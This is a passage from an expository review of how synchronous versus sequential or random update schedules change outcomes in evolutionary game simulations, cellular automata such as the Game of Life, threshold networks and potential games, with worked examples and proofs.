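In a Stag Hunt with T below 1 and S above −1, the range they studied, 4T is always less than 4 and 6 + 2S is always more than 4. The defectors beside a lone convert therefore never cause it to switch back, so sequential updating cannot stall the front as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a Snowdrift game with T = 1.8 and S = 0.2, the front of cooperators advances when players update together, because a cooperator there earns 5.6 and a defector earns 5.4. If only one defector switches to cooperation, its defecting neighbors earn 7.2 and its cooperating neighbors earn at most 6.4, so it switches back. A defector at a corner earns 5 × 1.8 = 9, more than the maximum of 8 for a cooperator without self-play. This game lies inside the region where Roca and colleagues found differences between update schedules, although the calculation doesn't reproduce the region's exact limits.

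When S = 0, leaving out self-play also narrows the range of b in which the schedule should matter. Without self-play, the range runs from 1.6, above which defection spreads from corners, to about 1.67, below which cooperators advance in unison. With self-play, the range is 1.8 to 2.0, three times as wide. By having players play themselves, Nowak and May therefore made their model more vulnerable to Huberman and Glance's objection.

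Deterministic copying makes it possible for the schedule to affect cooperation, but the payoffs also have to allow it. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* uses a game in which two players each claim a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus. The most successful player in a neighborhood takes over the site, yet synchronous and asynchronous updating gave very similar results.

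In Snowdrift, the schedule can even determine whether living on a grid helps or hurts cooperation. EvoLudo, a website with interactive simulations of evolutionary games, has a version with mixed strategies, in which each player cooperates with some probability and passes that probability on with small random changes. At settings where a population without spatial structure cooperated about 30% of the time, a population on a grid with synchronous updating cooperated only about 10% of the time. With one-at-a-time updating and the same parameters, cooperation on the grid rose above the level in the unstructured population. This is a demonstration, not a systematic survey, but its update rule occasionally lets players with lower payoffs spread, so the result fits Grilo and Correia's finding that sequential updating tends to help cooperators when copying is imperfect.

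### The order of events within one update

A program that updates one player at a time must still order the steps within each update. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) compared two such orders in a game played in groups of five on a 70 × 70 grid. In the birth–death order, the program picks a player to reproduce, favoring those with high payoffs, and the offspring then replaces a neighbor. In the death–birth order, a random player dies first, and its neighbors then compete for the empty site.

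With the same parameters, around 18% of players cooperated in the birth–death version and around 90% in the death–birth version. The results differ because the update determines who competes with whom. In a birth–death update, a cooperator and a defector that compete are neighbors, so the cooperator has already raised its rival's payoff. In a death–birth update, the competitors are neighbors of an empty site but usually not of each other, so the cooperator's help usually goes to players other than its rival.

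The gap between the two versions is as large as many of the gaps between synchronous and sequential updating. Two programs both described as using "asynchronous updating" could therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

### Changes that two players have to make together

Simultaneous updating can also help cooperation without spatial fronts. *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (Wardil and da Silva, 2018) uses a model with no grid, in which everyone plays everyone else. Each player keeps a separate strategy for each opponent, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another.

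To update, a player compares its total payoff with that of a randomly chosen opponent. If the opponent's total is higher, the player may copy the strategy that the opponent uses against it. The player then uses that strategy in the relationship where its current payoff is lowest. Cooperating with a defector gives the lowest payoff, followed by mutual defection.

Under this rule, any pair who already cooperate with each other keep doing so, because a player who copies defection always has a relationship with a lower payoff in which to use it. In a random start with 50% cooperation, both players cooperate in 25% of pairs, so cooperation cannot fall below 25%.

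Cooperation can rise permanently only if two players who defect against each other both switch to cooperation at the same time. If one switches first, the relationship becomes that player's worst-paying one and the partner's best-paying one. The partner then has no reason to change, and the player who switched will return to defection there when it next copies a defector. In the simulations, cooperation stayed near 25% under one-at-a-time updating and reached 100% under synchronous updating.

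The second result takes a long time to appear because two players must happen to choose the same relationship in the same step, which becomes less likely as the population grows. In Wardil and da Silva's synchronous runs, which used only 40 players, cooperation fell close to its minimum and then climbed slowly. They found that in an infinitely large population the climb would never begin. In a large population, the two schedules could therefore look identical throughout any simulation of practical length.

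Wu and Rong (2014), in *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar advantage for joint changes among players who do not copy each other. Each player on a 201 × 201 grid has four neighbors and an aspiration, which is a payoff it regards as good enough. A player that earns less than its aspiration will probably switch to the other strategy. About half the players cooperate when aspirations are very low, because nobody switches, and also when they are very high, because everybody switches whatever they earn.

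At intermediate aspirations, synchronous updating raised cooperation and sequential updating lowered it. Cooperation reached 100% under synchronous updating when a cooperator gave up 0.1 to give a neighbor 1.1, but stayed below 50% under sequential updating at every level of aspiration. Wu and Rong's explanation is that when many dissatisfied defectors in a cluster switch together, they immediately benefit from each other's cooperation and have no reason to switch back. If only one switches, its neighbors exploit it and it soon returns to defection.

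They then added a third strategy, extortion, which lets a player take a larger share of the gains than its partner. The difference between the schedules largely disappeared, and intermediate aspirations now favored cooperation under both. Cooperators and extortioners settled into a checkerboard pattern, which broke up the clusters of identical players that could otherwise switch together. A modeler who included extortion from the start might have concluded that the schedule did not matter for this kind of learning.

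Repeated games between the same partners add another kind of timing, because players may take turns within the game. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) compares simultaneous and alternating moves in repeated games whose stakes can change from round to round. Alternating moves tended to reduce cooperation, except at certain values of the probabilities that determine which game the players face next. This comparison concerns when players act toward each other, so it is not direct evidence about when they should revise their strategies.

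*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) tests the timing of revisions in an unstructured population playing repeated games. Its main model updates everyone at once, and the paper repeats the simulations with one randomly chosen player revising its strategy at a time. With 100 players, evolution failed to reach the best outcome in some of the games, but with 1,000 players it succeeded in almost all of them. In Wardil and da Silva's model, by contrast, a larger population makes the benefits of synchronous updating harder to reach and doesn't improve the result when players change one at a time.

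## Which other simulated patterns depend on the schedule?

Researchers knew of patterns that depend on the schedule nine years before Huberman and Glance's rerun, in models without players or payoffs. In 1984, T. E. Ingerson and R. L. Buvel set out to estimate "how much of the interesting behavior of cellular automata comes from synchronous modeling". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same update rule. Ingerson and Buvel studied the simplest kind, the elementary automata, in which the cells form a single row, usually closed into a ring. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

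Ingerson and Buvel found that changing the schedule transformed the patterns produced by some rules and left others unchanged. Fatès and Morvan (2005), in *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata*, point out that this comparison was purely qualitative. For some rules, a short argument is enough to show why the schedule does or doesn't matter.

Under rule 128, a cell that updates becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbors are already 1. A 0 therefore stays 0, and any 1 beside it becomes 0 at its next update. If the starting ring contains at least one 0, every cell ends up as 0 under any schedule that keeps updating every cell, and the schedule affects only how long this takes.

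Under rule 2, a cell that updates becomes 1 only if it and its left neighbor are 0 and its right neighbor is 1. With synchronous updating, a lone 1 moves left one cell per step, because the cell on its left becomes 1 at the same moment as the 1 becomes 0. At α = 0.9, there is a 9% chance in each step that the 1 updates but the cell on its left does not, in which case the 1 disappears. Fatès and Morvan found that the ring ended as all 0s at every synchrony rate they tested below 1. Like the straight front of cooperators at b = 1.85, the traveling 1 depends on neighboring cells changing at the same time.

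### A survey of every elementary rule

Many of the 256 rules are mirror images of each other, or the same rule with 0 and 1 exchanged, which leaves 88 distinct rules. Fatès and Morvan tested all 88 on a ring of 50 cells. They generated seven random starting rows, with 1s in 20% to 80% of the cells, and ran each at nine synchrony rates from 0.2 to 1. After 5,000 steps, they averaged the share of 1s over the next 1,000 steps.

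They then measured the change in this share between α = 1 and α = 0.9, and the largest change between any two neighboring rates below that. They sorted the rules by whether each change was above or below about 0.1.

| Change from α = 1 to 0.9 | Largest change at lower α | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 61 | rule 232 |
| large | small | 12 | rule 2 |
| small | large | 8 | rule 50 |
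| large | large | 7 | rule 170 |

A reasonable estimate is that around two-thirds of the 88 rules are robust. Fatès and Morvan give no overall share, but their lists put 27 rules in the last three groups, which leaves 61, or 69%. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the share of 1s can stay the same while the pattern changes. Under rules 22 and 30, it stays near one half although the pattern goes through a clear transition. Fatès also gives rule 110 as an example of an abrupt change just below α = 1, but the 2005 lists do not include it.

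Eleven of the rules were robust in a stronger sense, because each starting row led to exactly the same final state at every synchrony rate. They include rule 128, but also rule 0, which turns every cell into 0, and rule 204, which never changes any cell. Modelers have little reason to choose rules like these, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how many published agent-based models are robust.

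Rule 232 is also robust to changes in the schedule. Each cell takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbors. Two adjacent cells in the same state never change, because each already matches the majority. A random starting row contains many such pairs, and only the stretches of alternating 0s and 1s between them can change. The schedule can therefore shift the edge of a block of matching cells by a few cells but cannot remove it.

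It is hard to tell from a synchronous run how sensitive a rule is to the schedule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had classified the elementary rules by the look of their synchronous patterns, but Fatès and Morvan found that rules in the same class could differ in sensitivity. For example, rules 122 and 146 both look chaotic, but only rule 122 proved robust.

### Does the order have to be random?

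Ingerson and Buvel introduced random order and asynchronous updating together, so their results do not separate the effects of the two. Kanada made this criticism in *Asynchronous 1D Cellular Automata and the Effects of Fluctuation and Randomness* (1997) and changed only the order, always updating one cell at a time. One version picked cells at random, and the other went around a ring of 152 cells in jumps of 75.

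Some rules gave much the same pattern in regular and random order. Under rule 146, however, regions of 1s always died out in random order, whereas in regular order they could travel around the ring forever unless they cancelled each other out. Rule 105 produced visible waves in regular order but no visible structure in random order. Kanada calls patterns that disappear with a little randomness "phantoms", because they would almost never occur in the real world. Most of these comparisons were made by eye, but the differences are plain enough that fine measurement isn't needed.

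Grilo and Correia found that regular and random timing gave almost the same level of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma. Kanada's results show that this is not true of every model.

A regular update order can also create spurious correlations between cells if it follows the layout of the grid. Under rule 170, each cell in a ring copies its right neighbor. If a program updates the cells from left to right, each cell copies a neighbor that has not yet changed, and the whole pattern shifts by one place, much as it does under synchronous updating. If the program goes from right to left, each cell copies a neighbor that has just changed, so one state spreads around the whole ring in a single pass. Birgitt Schönfisch and André de Roos analyzed such correlations in 1999. Fatès and Morvan report that, of the schedules Schönfisch and de Roos studied, only picking cells at random with equal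 probability introduced no spurious correlations.

### The Game of Life

John Horton Conway's Game of Life is the best-known cellular automaton. Each cell on a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Under synchronous updating, a random starting grid eventually settles into scattered small patterns, most of them still and some repeating in short cycles.

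In 1994, Hugues Bersini and Vincent Detours updated the cells one at a time in random order. The live cells formed a dense labyrinth, which eventually froze. Bersini and Detours concluded that asynchronous updating stabilizes the system. But their grids had at most 20 × 20 cells, and according to Fatès, later work linked the freezing to this small size. A small labyrinth can by chance reach an arrangement in which no cell would change, but on a large grid, every part of the labyrinth would have to reach such an arrangement at the same time.

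Blok and Bergersen (1999), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous updating in the "game of Life"*, varied the synchrony rate α on grids from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 cells and found a threshold at about 0.906. Above it, the grid stopped changing, with about 2.6% of cells alive. The only difference from the synchronous game was that repeating patterns could not survive.

The blinker, the simplest repeating pattern, shows why such patterns disappear. It is a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. At each step, its two end cells die and the two dead cells beside its center come alive, so four cells must change at once. When each cell has a 95% chance of updating (α = 0.95), at least one of the four fails to update in about 19% of steps, which breaks the cycle.

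Below the threshold, activity continued for as long as Blok and Bergersen ran the model, and the share of live cells rose continuously as α fell. *Nonsynchronous updating in the multiverse of cellular automata* (2015) reports the share when cells update one at a time. On a 100 × 50 grid, 43.6% of cells were alive in the long run when the program picked cells at random, compared with 40.8% under another one-at-a-time schedule, which the paper calls sequential. Most of the change therefore comes from giving up synchronous updating, but the choice of asynchronous schedule still shifts the result by almost three percentage points.

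Saif and Gade also found a threshold near α = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Cooperation collapsed abruptly below their threshold, whereas in the Game of Life the number of live cells begins to grow. Fatès reports that the Game of Life threshold also varies strongly with the regularity of the grid, and that the transition becomes harder to observe as researchers remove links between cells. The title of the underlying study gives the general result: *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness to asynchrony*.

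Physicists had proposed that the synchronous Game of Life showed self-organized criticality, meaning that it drifts by itself to a tipping point at which disturbances of every size occur. Most systems reach a tipping point only if someone tunes a parameter to the right value. Blok and Bergersen argue that the synchrony rate is such a parameter and that Conway's rules set it to 1, which happens to be close to the tipping point they found at 0.906.

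The Game of Life and the elementary rules also show that a lower synchrony rate has no fixed tendency to calm a system or to stir it up. Under rule 50, a 1 that updates always becomes 0, and a 0 becomes 1 if at least one of its neighbors is 1. Synchronous updating spreads a lone 1 into a growing pattern:

```
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 1 0 0
0 1 0 1 0 1 0
```

The pattern grows because the 1s stay apart, so each has 0s on both sides to convert. When cells update at different moments, 1s end up side by side and have fewer neighboring 0s to convert. Below a critical synchrony rate, all the 1s die out.

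Rule 6 has both kinds of transition. Fatès and Morvan found that activity disappeared as soon as the synchrony rate α fell below 1 but returned below about 0.3. A researcher who tested only synchronous updating and a very low α would see activity in both cases and miss the wide range in between where it dies out.

### A game in which nobody copies

Most of the evidence on games comes from simulations in which players copy their neighbors. Fort and Viola (2005), in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, used players who respond only to their own payoffs. Each player keeps its choice if its total payoff is positive, changes it if the total is negative, and tosses a coin if the total is zero. This strategy is called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". Each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection. When a defector meets a cooperator,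 the defector scores τ and the cooperator scores −τ.

On a 100 × 100 grid with four neighbors per player and τ below 3, 48.5% of the players cooperated in the long run under synchronous updating. The sizes of defector clusters followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.79, so clusters ten times as large were about 62 times as rare. Fluctuations in the number of cooperators over time also followed a power law. Fort and Viola interpreted both power laws as evidence of self-organized criticality.

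When each player updated immediately after playing, both power laws disappeared and cooperation fell by 14 percentage points, to about 34%. Fort and Viola explored this schedule in less detail, but the fall is far larger than the 0.2-point uncertainty they give for the synchronous figure. As in the Game of Life, the apparent self-organized criticality depended on synchronous updating.

Cooperation dropped under both schedules when τ passed 3, from 48.5% to 28% with synchronous updating and from 34% to 23% with sequential updating. This happened because a cooperator with three cooperating neighbors and one defecting neighbor earns 3 − τ, so it stays a cooperator if τ is below 3 and switches if τ is above 3. The schedule doesn't change this threshold, although it affects how many players have such neighbors.

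### Oscillating values, genes and habitats

Agents with only two possible states might seem unusually sensitive to timing, because they can't respond by a small amount. Lumer and Nicolis (1994), in *Synchronous versus asynchronous dynamics in spatially distributed systems*, found large effects in coupled map lattices, where each site holds a number that can vary continuously. When a site updates, it applies the formula

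f(x) = 1 − ax²

to its own number and to those of its two neighbors, then takes a weighted average of the results. Lumer and Nicolis divided each unit of time into K slots and gave every site one slot per unit, so all sites updated equally often. At K = 1, they all updated together.

With 100 sites, a = 1.75 and half the weight on the neighbors, synchronous updating produced chaotic fluctuations. When Lumer and Nicolis used 20 slots and reassigned them at random in every unit of time, all the sites settled at one constant value. When they kept the slot assignments fixed, the sites continued to oscillate, and their values nearly repeated every two units of time.

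The constant value is about 0.522, which the formula leaves unchanged. Asynchronous updating can make it stable because neighbors that update at different times partly cancel each other's errors. Suppose every site is 0.01 too high. A synchronous update makes every site about 0.018 too low, and the error grows from step to step. If one site updates alone, it also becomes about 0.018 too low. But the neighbor that updates next averages this low value with others that are still too high, so it ends up only about 0.005 too low.

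Random Boolean networks, simple models of gene regulation, also lose their repeating cycles under random updating. Each gene is on or off, and a fixed rule, drawn at random when the modeler builds the network, determines its next state from those of a few other genes. A finite network has finitely many states, so under synchronous updating it must eventually revisit one. It then repeats the same cycle forever, or stays put if the cycle is one state long. Harvey and Bossomaier reported in 1997 that under random updating, the only exactly repeatable outcomes are the single states where the network stays put. A network that does not reach one may stay within a limited set of states, moving among them in no fixed order. They called such a set a loose attractor.

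In ecology, Ruxton and Saravia studied how the order of events affects a model of a species colonizing a habitat. They recommend matching the schedule to the physical system and describing it precisely enough for others to reproduce the experiment. Fatès and Morvan cite a model of urban settlement whose behavior also differed greatly between synchronous and asynchronous updating. Its synchrony rate depended on how able people were to move elsewhere, so a modeler could in principle estimate such a rate from data instead of choosing it for convenience.

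### What changed when the schedule changed

These cases fall into four groups according to what the schedule altered.

| What the schedule changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only repeating patterns | blinkers in the Game of Life at α between 0.906 and 1 |
| The final state | rule 2; the Game of Life below 0.906; the Pavlov game; coupled map lattices |
| Only the time taken to arrive | rule 128 |
| Only the spread between runs | the average share of 1s under rule 170 |

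Repeating patterns depend most on the schedule, because each step of a cycle requires particular cells to change at the same time. Fixed points are the same under every schedule, as in the two-agent matching example, but many of the differences in final state occurred because one schedule led to a fixed point that another never reached.

Differences in speed are easy to mistake for differences in outcome. Kanada found that rules 32 and 100 ended in similar patterns under random and regular order but took longer to reach them under random order. Stopping the runs early would have made the outcomes look different.

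A change in the spread of results across runs can go unnoticed when the average stays the same. Under rule 170, each cell copies its right-hand neighbour. Synchronous updating therefore shifts the whole row around the ring without changing the number of 1s, so a row that starts with 60% 1s keeps 60% forever. With α below 1, cells copy at different moments and form large blocks of 0s and 1s. The boundaries between blocks drift at random until they meet and vanish, leaving every cell in the same state. All cells are equally likely to pass their state to the left, so the expected share of 1s stays at 60%. About 60% of runs therefore end with all 1s and 40% with all 0s.

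The average over many runs is 60% under either schedule. Fatès and Morvan used one run for each setting so that averaging could not make a rule like this look robust.

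## Which results can be proved not to depend on the schedule?

The broadest result that doesn't depend on the schedule concerns fixed points. If every agent's update rule is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same next state, synchronous and sequential updating have the same fixed points.

If synchronous updating leaves a state of the whole system unchanged, then updating the agents one at a time also leaves it unchanged. Synchronous updating applies every agent's rule to that state, so each rule must return the state its agent already has. When the agents take turns, the first agent therefore stays as it is. The second agent's rule is then applied to the same system state, so that agent also stays as it is, and so on to the end of the round.

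For the other direction, suppose a full sequential round leaves the system unchanged. Each agent has only one turn, so any agent that changed during the round would still be in its new state at the end. So no agent changed, and each one applied its rule to the original system state. Synchronous updating would therefore leave that state unchanged too.

The condition of one turn per round matters because an agent that reverses its state at every turn would end each round in its starting state if it had two turns per round. A researcher who recorded states only at the end of each round would mistake this for a fixed point, although the agent never stops changing.

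The proof does not establish whether a run reaches a fixed point or, if it does, which one it reaches from a given start. The two agents trying to match never reach one if they always move at the same time. Universal defection is a fixed point of Nowak and May's game, but at b = 1.85 only the sequential runs end there.

A stronger guarantee holds when agents can adopt something but never abandon it, and an extra adopter never makes anyone else less willing to adopt. The final set of adopters is then the same under every schedule that keeps giving all agents turns. Suppose one schedule produced adopters that another did not, and consider the earliest of them. Everyone who adopted before it also adopts under the other schedule, so its condition for adopting eventually holds there too. It would then adopt at its next turn, which contradicts the assumption. Rule 128 is an example, because its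 0s spread and never turn back into 1s.

### Threshold networks

When agents can change back, a proof that they settle needs more detail about the update rule. In a threshold network, every agent is in state 0 or 1. Agent i gives agent j a weight aᵢⱼ and becomes 1 if

Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ θᵢ,

where xⱼ is agent j's state and θᵢ is agent i's threshold. Otherwise it becomes 0. Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues (2011), in *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks*, list strikes, rumors and the adoption of new technology among the things researchers model with such rules.

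The main theorem requires symmetric weights, aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, which means that any two agents influence each other equally. Goles and Olivos proved in 1981 that a network with such weights always reaches a fixed point or a cycle of length two under synchronous updating. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that it settles into a fixed point if its agents update one at a time.

The sequential argument uses a quantity called the energy. If no agent gives weight to itself, the energy is

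E = −½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ.

When agent i switches from 0 to 1, E changes by θᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. This change cannot be positive, because the agent switches only if the sum has reached its threshold. A switch from 1 to 0 lowers E, because it happens only if the sum is below the threshold. Lowering every threshold by a small enough amount removes exact ties without changing any decision, so every switch then lowers E. Since E can take only finitely many values, the switching must stop.

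Symmetry matters because when agent i switches, E changes by the average of aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ for each active neighbor j, but the agent uses only aᵢⱼ to decide. If aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ differ, an agent can follow its rule and still raise E.

When several agents switch at once, E can rise even with symmetric weights. The synchronous proof therefore uses an energy that spans two consecutive steps:

−Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢ(t)xⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ θᵢ[xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)].

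With symmetric weights, exchanging t and t−1 leaves this quantity the same. Its change from one step to the next is therefore

−Σᵢ [xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)] × [Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) − θᵢ].

With ties removed, agent i is in state 1 at t+1 exactly when the second bracket is positive. The energy therefore falls whenever any agent's state differs from its state two steps earlier. It cannot fall forever, so eventually every agent is in the same state as two steps earlier. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) uses an energy argument of this kind. Goles and Olivos, in their own proof, which Kuhlman and colleagues translate from the French, assume a longer cycle and derive a contradiction.

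Without symmetry, the length of a cycle can depend on the update order. Under Rule 170, each cell copies a neighbor that does not copy it back. On a ring of 50 cells, a lone 1 circles the ring every 50 steps under synchronous updating, but every 49 rounds when cells update from left to right.

The theorem also fails for some schedules between the two extremes. *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism* (2021) considers symmetric networks in which an agent becomes 1 only if all its neighbors are 1. Under a schedule that repeats every three steps, these networks can have cycles whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the number of agents.

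With a small change to the rule, sequential updating can even produce longer cycles than synchronous updating. Kuhlman and colleagues gave each agent two thresholds, one for switching on and a higher one for staying on. A pedestrian, for example, may start to cross against the light but turn back when few others follow. Under synchronous updating, the system still ends in either a fixed point or a cycle of length two. Under a fixed sequential order, it still reaches a fixed point if the thresholds differ by at most 1, but cycles of any length are possible if they differ by 2.

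In their example, agents on a ring count how many of themselves and their two neighbors are on. An agent that is off switches on if the count is at least 1, and an agent that is on stays on only if the count is 3. An agent with exactly one active neighbor therefore changes state whenever it is updated, because it counts 1 when off and 2 when on. On a ring of four agents, updating in order around the ring gives a cycle of length three, which synchronous updating cannot produce.

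### Potential games

A similar argument applies to many games. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function Φ of all the players' choices changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players move one at a time and only when they gain, Φ rises with every move. With finitely many combinations of strategies, the moves must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing alone. A symmetric threshold network is a game of this kind, with −E as its potential.

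Simultaneous improvement can go on forever. Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, gives a game in which both players always receive the same payoff, so the payoff itself is the potential:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 0 | 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 3 | 1 |

If both players start at a, each does best by switching to b. If they switch together, they get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 or 2 they expected. Both then do best by switching back, so their payoff alternates between 0 and 1. If they move one at a time, they stop at a payoff of 3 when player 1 goes first and 2 when player 2 does.

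### Does noise pick the same outcome?

Noise can remove this dependence on who goes first. Under the logit rule, a player who revises chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), so mistakes become rarer as β grows. If one randomly chosen player revises at a time, the long-run share of time a potential game spends in each state is proportional to e^(βΦ). *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) explains this result using costs instead of payoffs. At β = 5, Bosshard's players spend 99.3% of their time at the outcome worth 3, wherever they start. As β grows further, the share of time spent in the states with the highest potential approaches 100%.

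However, the long run can take a great many revisions to reach. At β = 10, a pair at the outcome worth 2 would need about 44,000 revisions on average just to leave it.

In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) analyze the case where other groups of players may revise together. They assign each move a "waste", the payoff the revising players give up compared with their best replies. For each state, they find the set of moves that leads there from all other states with the least total waste. As noise vanishes, the process continues to spend a share of its time only in the states with the lowest total.

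In Bosshard's game, the outcome worth 3 is selected even if both players always revise together, because its total waste is 2, compared with 3 for each of the alternating states and 4 for the outcome worth 2. This does not hold for every game. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, call the selection of the highest potential a "knife-edge result", because it can fail if players may revise together or if the game is not an exact potential game. They describe a game in which two players each get 1 unless both choose B, when each gets 0. When both choose A, either can switch to B without lowering their payoff. If both may switch at once, they keep returning to the outcome worth 0 even as mistakes vanish.

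The damage can be large when players want to avoid each other. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, studied a game in which the players are jobs that each choose a machine and prefer a lightly loaded one. Suppose 11 equal jobs are on three machines with loads of 4, 4 and 3. A job on the first machine faces a load of 4 whether it stays or moves alone to the third, so all four may move there together. The first machine is then empty, so every job does best by moving to it, and all 11 may do so at once. Another joint move can then produce any arrangement. None of these moves requires a mistake, so every arrangement still occurs some of the time in the long run, including the one with all 11 jobs on one machine.

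For ten machines, Penna bounds the heaviest load at 1.5 times the optimum when jobs revise one at a time with vanishing noise. At the worst Nash equilibrium, the heaviest load is about 1.8 times the optimum. If any group of jobs may revise together with vanishing noise, it can come arbitrarily close to 10 times the optimum. Noise improves the worst-case outcome when jobs revise one at a time, but makes it worse than having no noise when groups may revise together.

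Results are more robust to the schedule in games where players benefit from making the same choice. In Penna's game of sharing the cost of a link between two points, the players find the cheapest link even when any group may revise, provided that one link is strictly cheapest. In *Robust stochastic stability*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2014) study symmetric games with two actions, where each action becomes more attractive as more players choose it. They prove that the outcome with the highest potential is selected in these games regardless of who may revise.

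Whether players reach some equilibrium also depends less on the schedule than which equilibrium they reach. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed in 2016 that players end up at strict Nash equilibria, where anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse, if two conditions hold. From every state, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time must lead to such an equilibrium, and each player must have some chance of revising alone. The second condition fails if all players always revise at once. In the same paper, they corrected their 2010 work, in which they had claimed convergence to equilibrium for more games than their proof covered.

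Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, changed the learning rule instead. Their variants still select the outcome with the highest potential when players update synchronously. One variant makes players revise less often as the noise falls, so that joint revisions almost never happen. Designers of the engineered systems that Marden and Shamma had in mind can choose the learning rule, but researchers modeling people or animals cannot.

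### When two orders are the same order

If two agents take consecutive turns and neither uses the other's state, swapping their turns provably does not change the result.

If three agents A, B and C are in a line, so that B sees both others but A and C do not see each other, they can update in six possible orders. The order ACB gives the same result as CAB, and BAC gives the same result as BCA. With ABC and CBA, that leaves at most four different maps from the state before a round to the state after it. The map depends only on which agent in each linked pair updates first, and two links allow 2 × 2 combinations. For ten agents in a line, 3,628,800 orders give at most 512 maps. If every agent sees every other, no such reduction is possible.

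If the model repeats a fixed order, moving the first agent to the end of the list only changes where each round begins, so the number and length of the cycles stay the same. Combining these moves with swaps can turn the order A, B, C into any of the other five. Kuhlman and colleagues use Macauley and Mortveit's general result that, on a network without loops, all fixed orders have the same numbers and lengths of cycles. The orders may still differ in which starting states lead to which cycle.

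In the spatial prisoner's dilemma, two agents have to be farther apart for the order of their updates not to matter. A player compares its neighbors' scores, which depend on the neighbors' own neighbors, so even players two cells apart can affect each other's decisions.

### A proof about cooperation on a grid

*The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (Duffy and Janssen, 2016) proves results for a sequential version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players have four neighbors on a grid whose edges wrap around, do not play themselves, and copy the best scorer. The temptation payoff b is between 1 and 4/3. In each round, the program lists the players who would switch strategies, shuffles the list, and lets each player reconsider in turn using current scores.

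For a small cluster, the order can determine survival. The grid below shows three cooperators among defectors at b = 1.2:

```
D 0     D 1.2   D 1.2   D 0
D 1.2   C 2     C 1     D 1.2
D 1.2   C 1     D 2.4   D 0
D 0     D 1.2   D 0     D 0
```

Four players would switch if updated next. The two outer cooperators, with 1 point each, would copy the defector with 2.4, and the defectors directly above and to the left of the central cooperator would copy that cooperator, which has 2. If one of those two defectors switches first, the central cooperator's score rises to 3. Both outer cooperators then stay, the other defector switches too, and the result is a stable cross of five cooperators. If an outer cooperator switches first, the central score falls to 1, no defector switches, and the cluster dies out. Each case has a probability of one half.

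From such cases, Duffy and Janssen calculated the final share of cooperators when each player starts as a cooperator with a small probability p. Single cooperators and pairs always disappear, and three in a row always grow to five. On a large grid with p in a suitable range, the final share is about 20p³. At p = 0.02 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, there would be roughly 20,000 cooperators at the start and about 160 at the end. Simulations on a grid of that size followed the cubic curve, with some deviation.

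They proved that, for any fixed probability p that a player starts as a cooperator, the final share of cooperators on a sufficiently large grid almost certainly exceeds p¹³. A defector earns b from each cooperating neighbor. After the first round, no defector has four such neighbors, so a defector earns at most 3b, which is less than 4. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 4, so neither it nor its neighbors ever switch. If a player and the 12 others within two steps all start as cooperators, which has probability p¹³, the central player keeps cooperating whatever the update order. The bound is very loose, guaranteeing 25% cooperation at p = 0.9 but only 0.01% at p = 0.5. The argument also depends on sequential updating, because several neighbors switching together could leave a defector surrounded by cooperators.

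Duffy and Janssen also proved that the process always stops on a ring. On the grid, it stopped in all their simulations, but they could not rule out endless cycles.

### Why these proofs cover few working models

Duffy and Janssen's limit on b excludes values from 1.8 to 2.0, where Huberman and Glance's objection applies. The theorem on threshold networks does not apply to the Game of Life, where a live cell with too many live neighbors dies, or to random Boolean networks, where one gene can affect another without being affected in return. It also does not apply to models of people who follow a celebrity or news source that does not follow them back.

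The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game for any choice of payoffs, including when many neighbors play it on a grid. But the guarantee for potential games holds only if players choose the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. Players who copy successful neighbors often choose a different strategy, which is how cooperation survives on the grid.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that the noisy selection result holds approximately when a game is close to a potential game but not exactly one, though the result still assumes the logit rule. If agents imitate each other, use several thresholds or respond to one-way influence, a researcher usually has to run the model under the alternative schedules and compare the results.

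## When is a result that depends on timing an artifact, and when is it a finding?

If a model gives different results under different schedules, comparing the runs does not show which result to believe. Huberman and Glance thought that, for most social systems, researchers should believe the asynchronous one. Their argument runs as follows:

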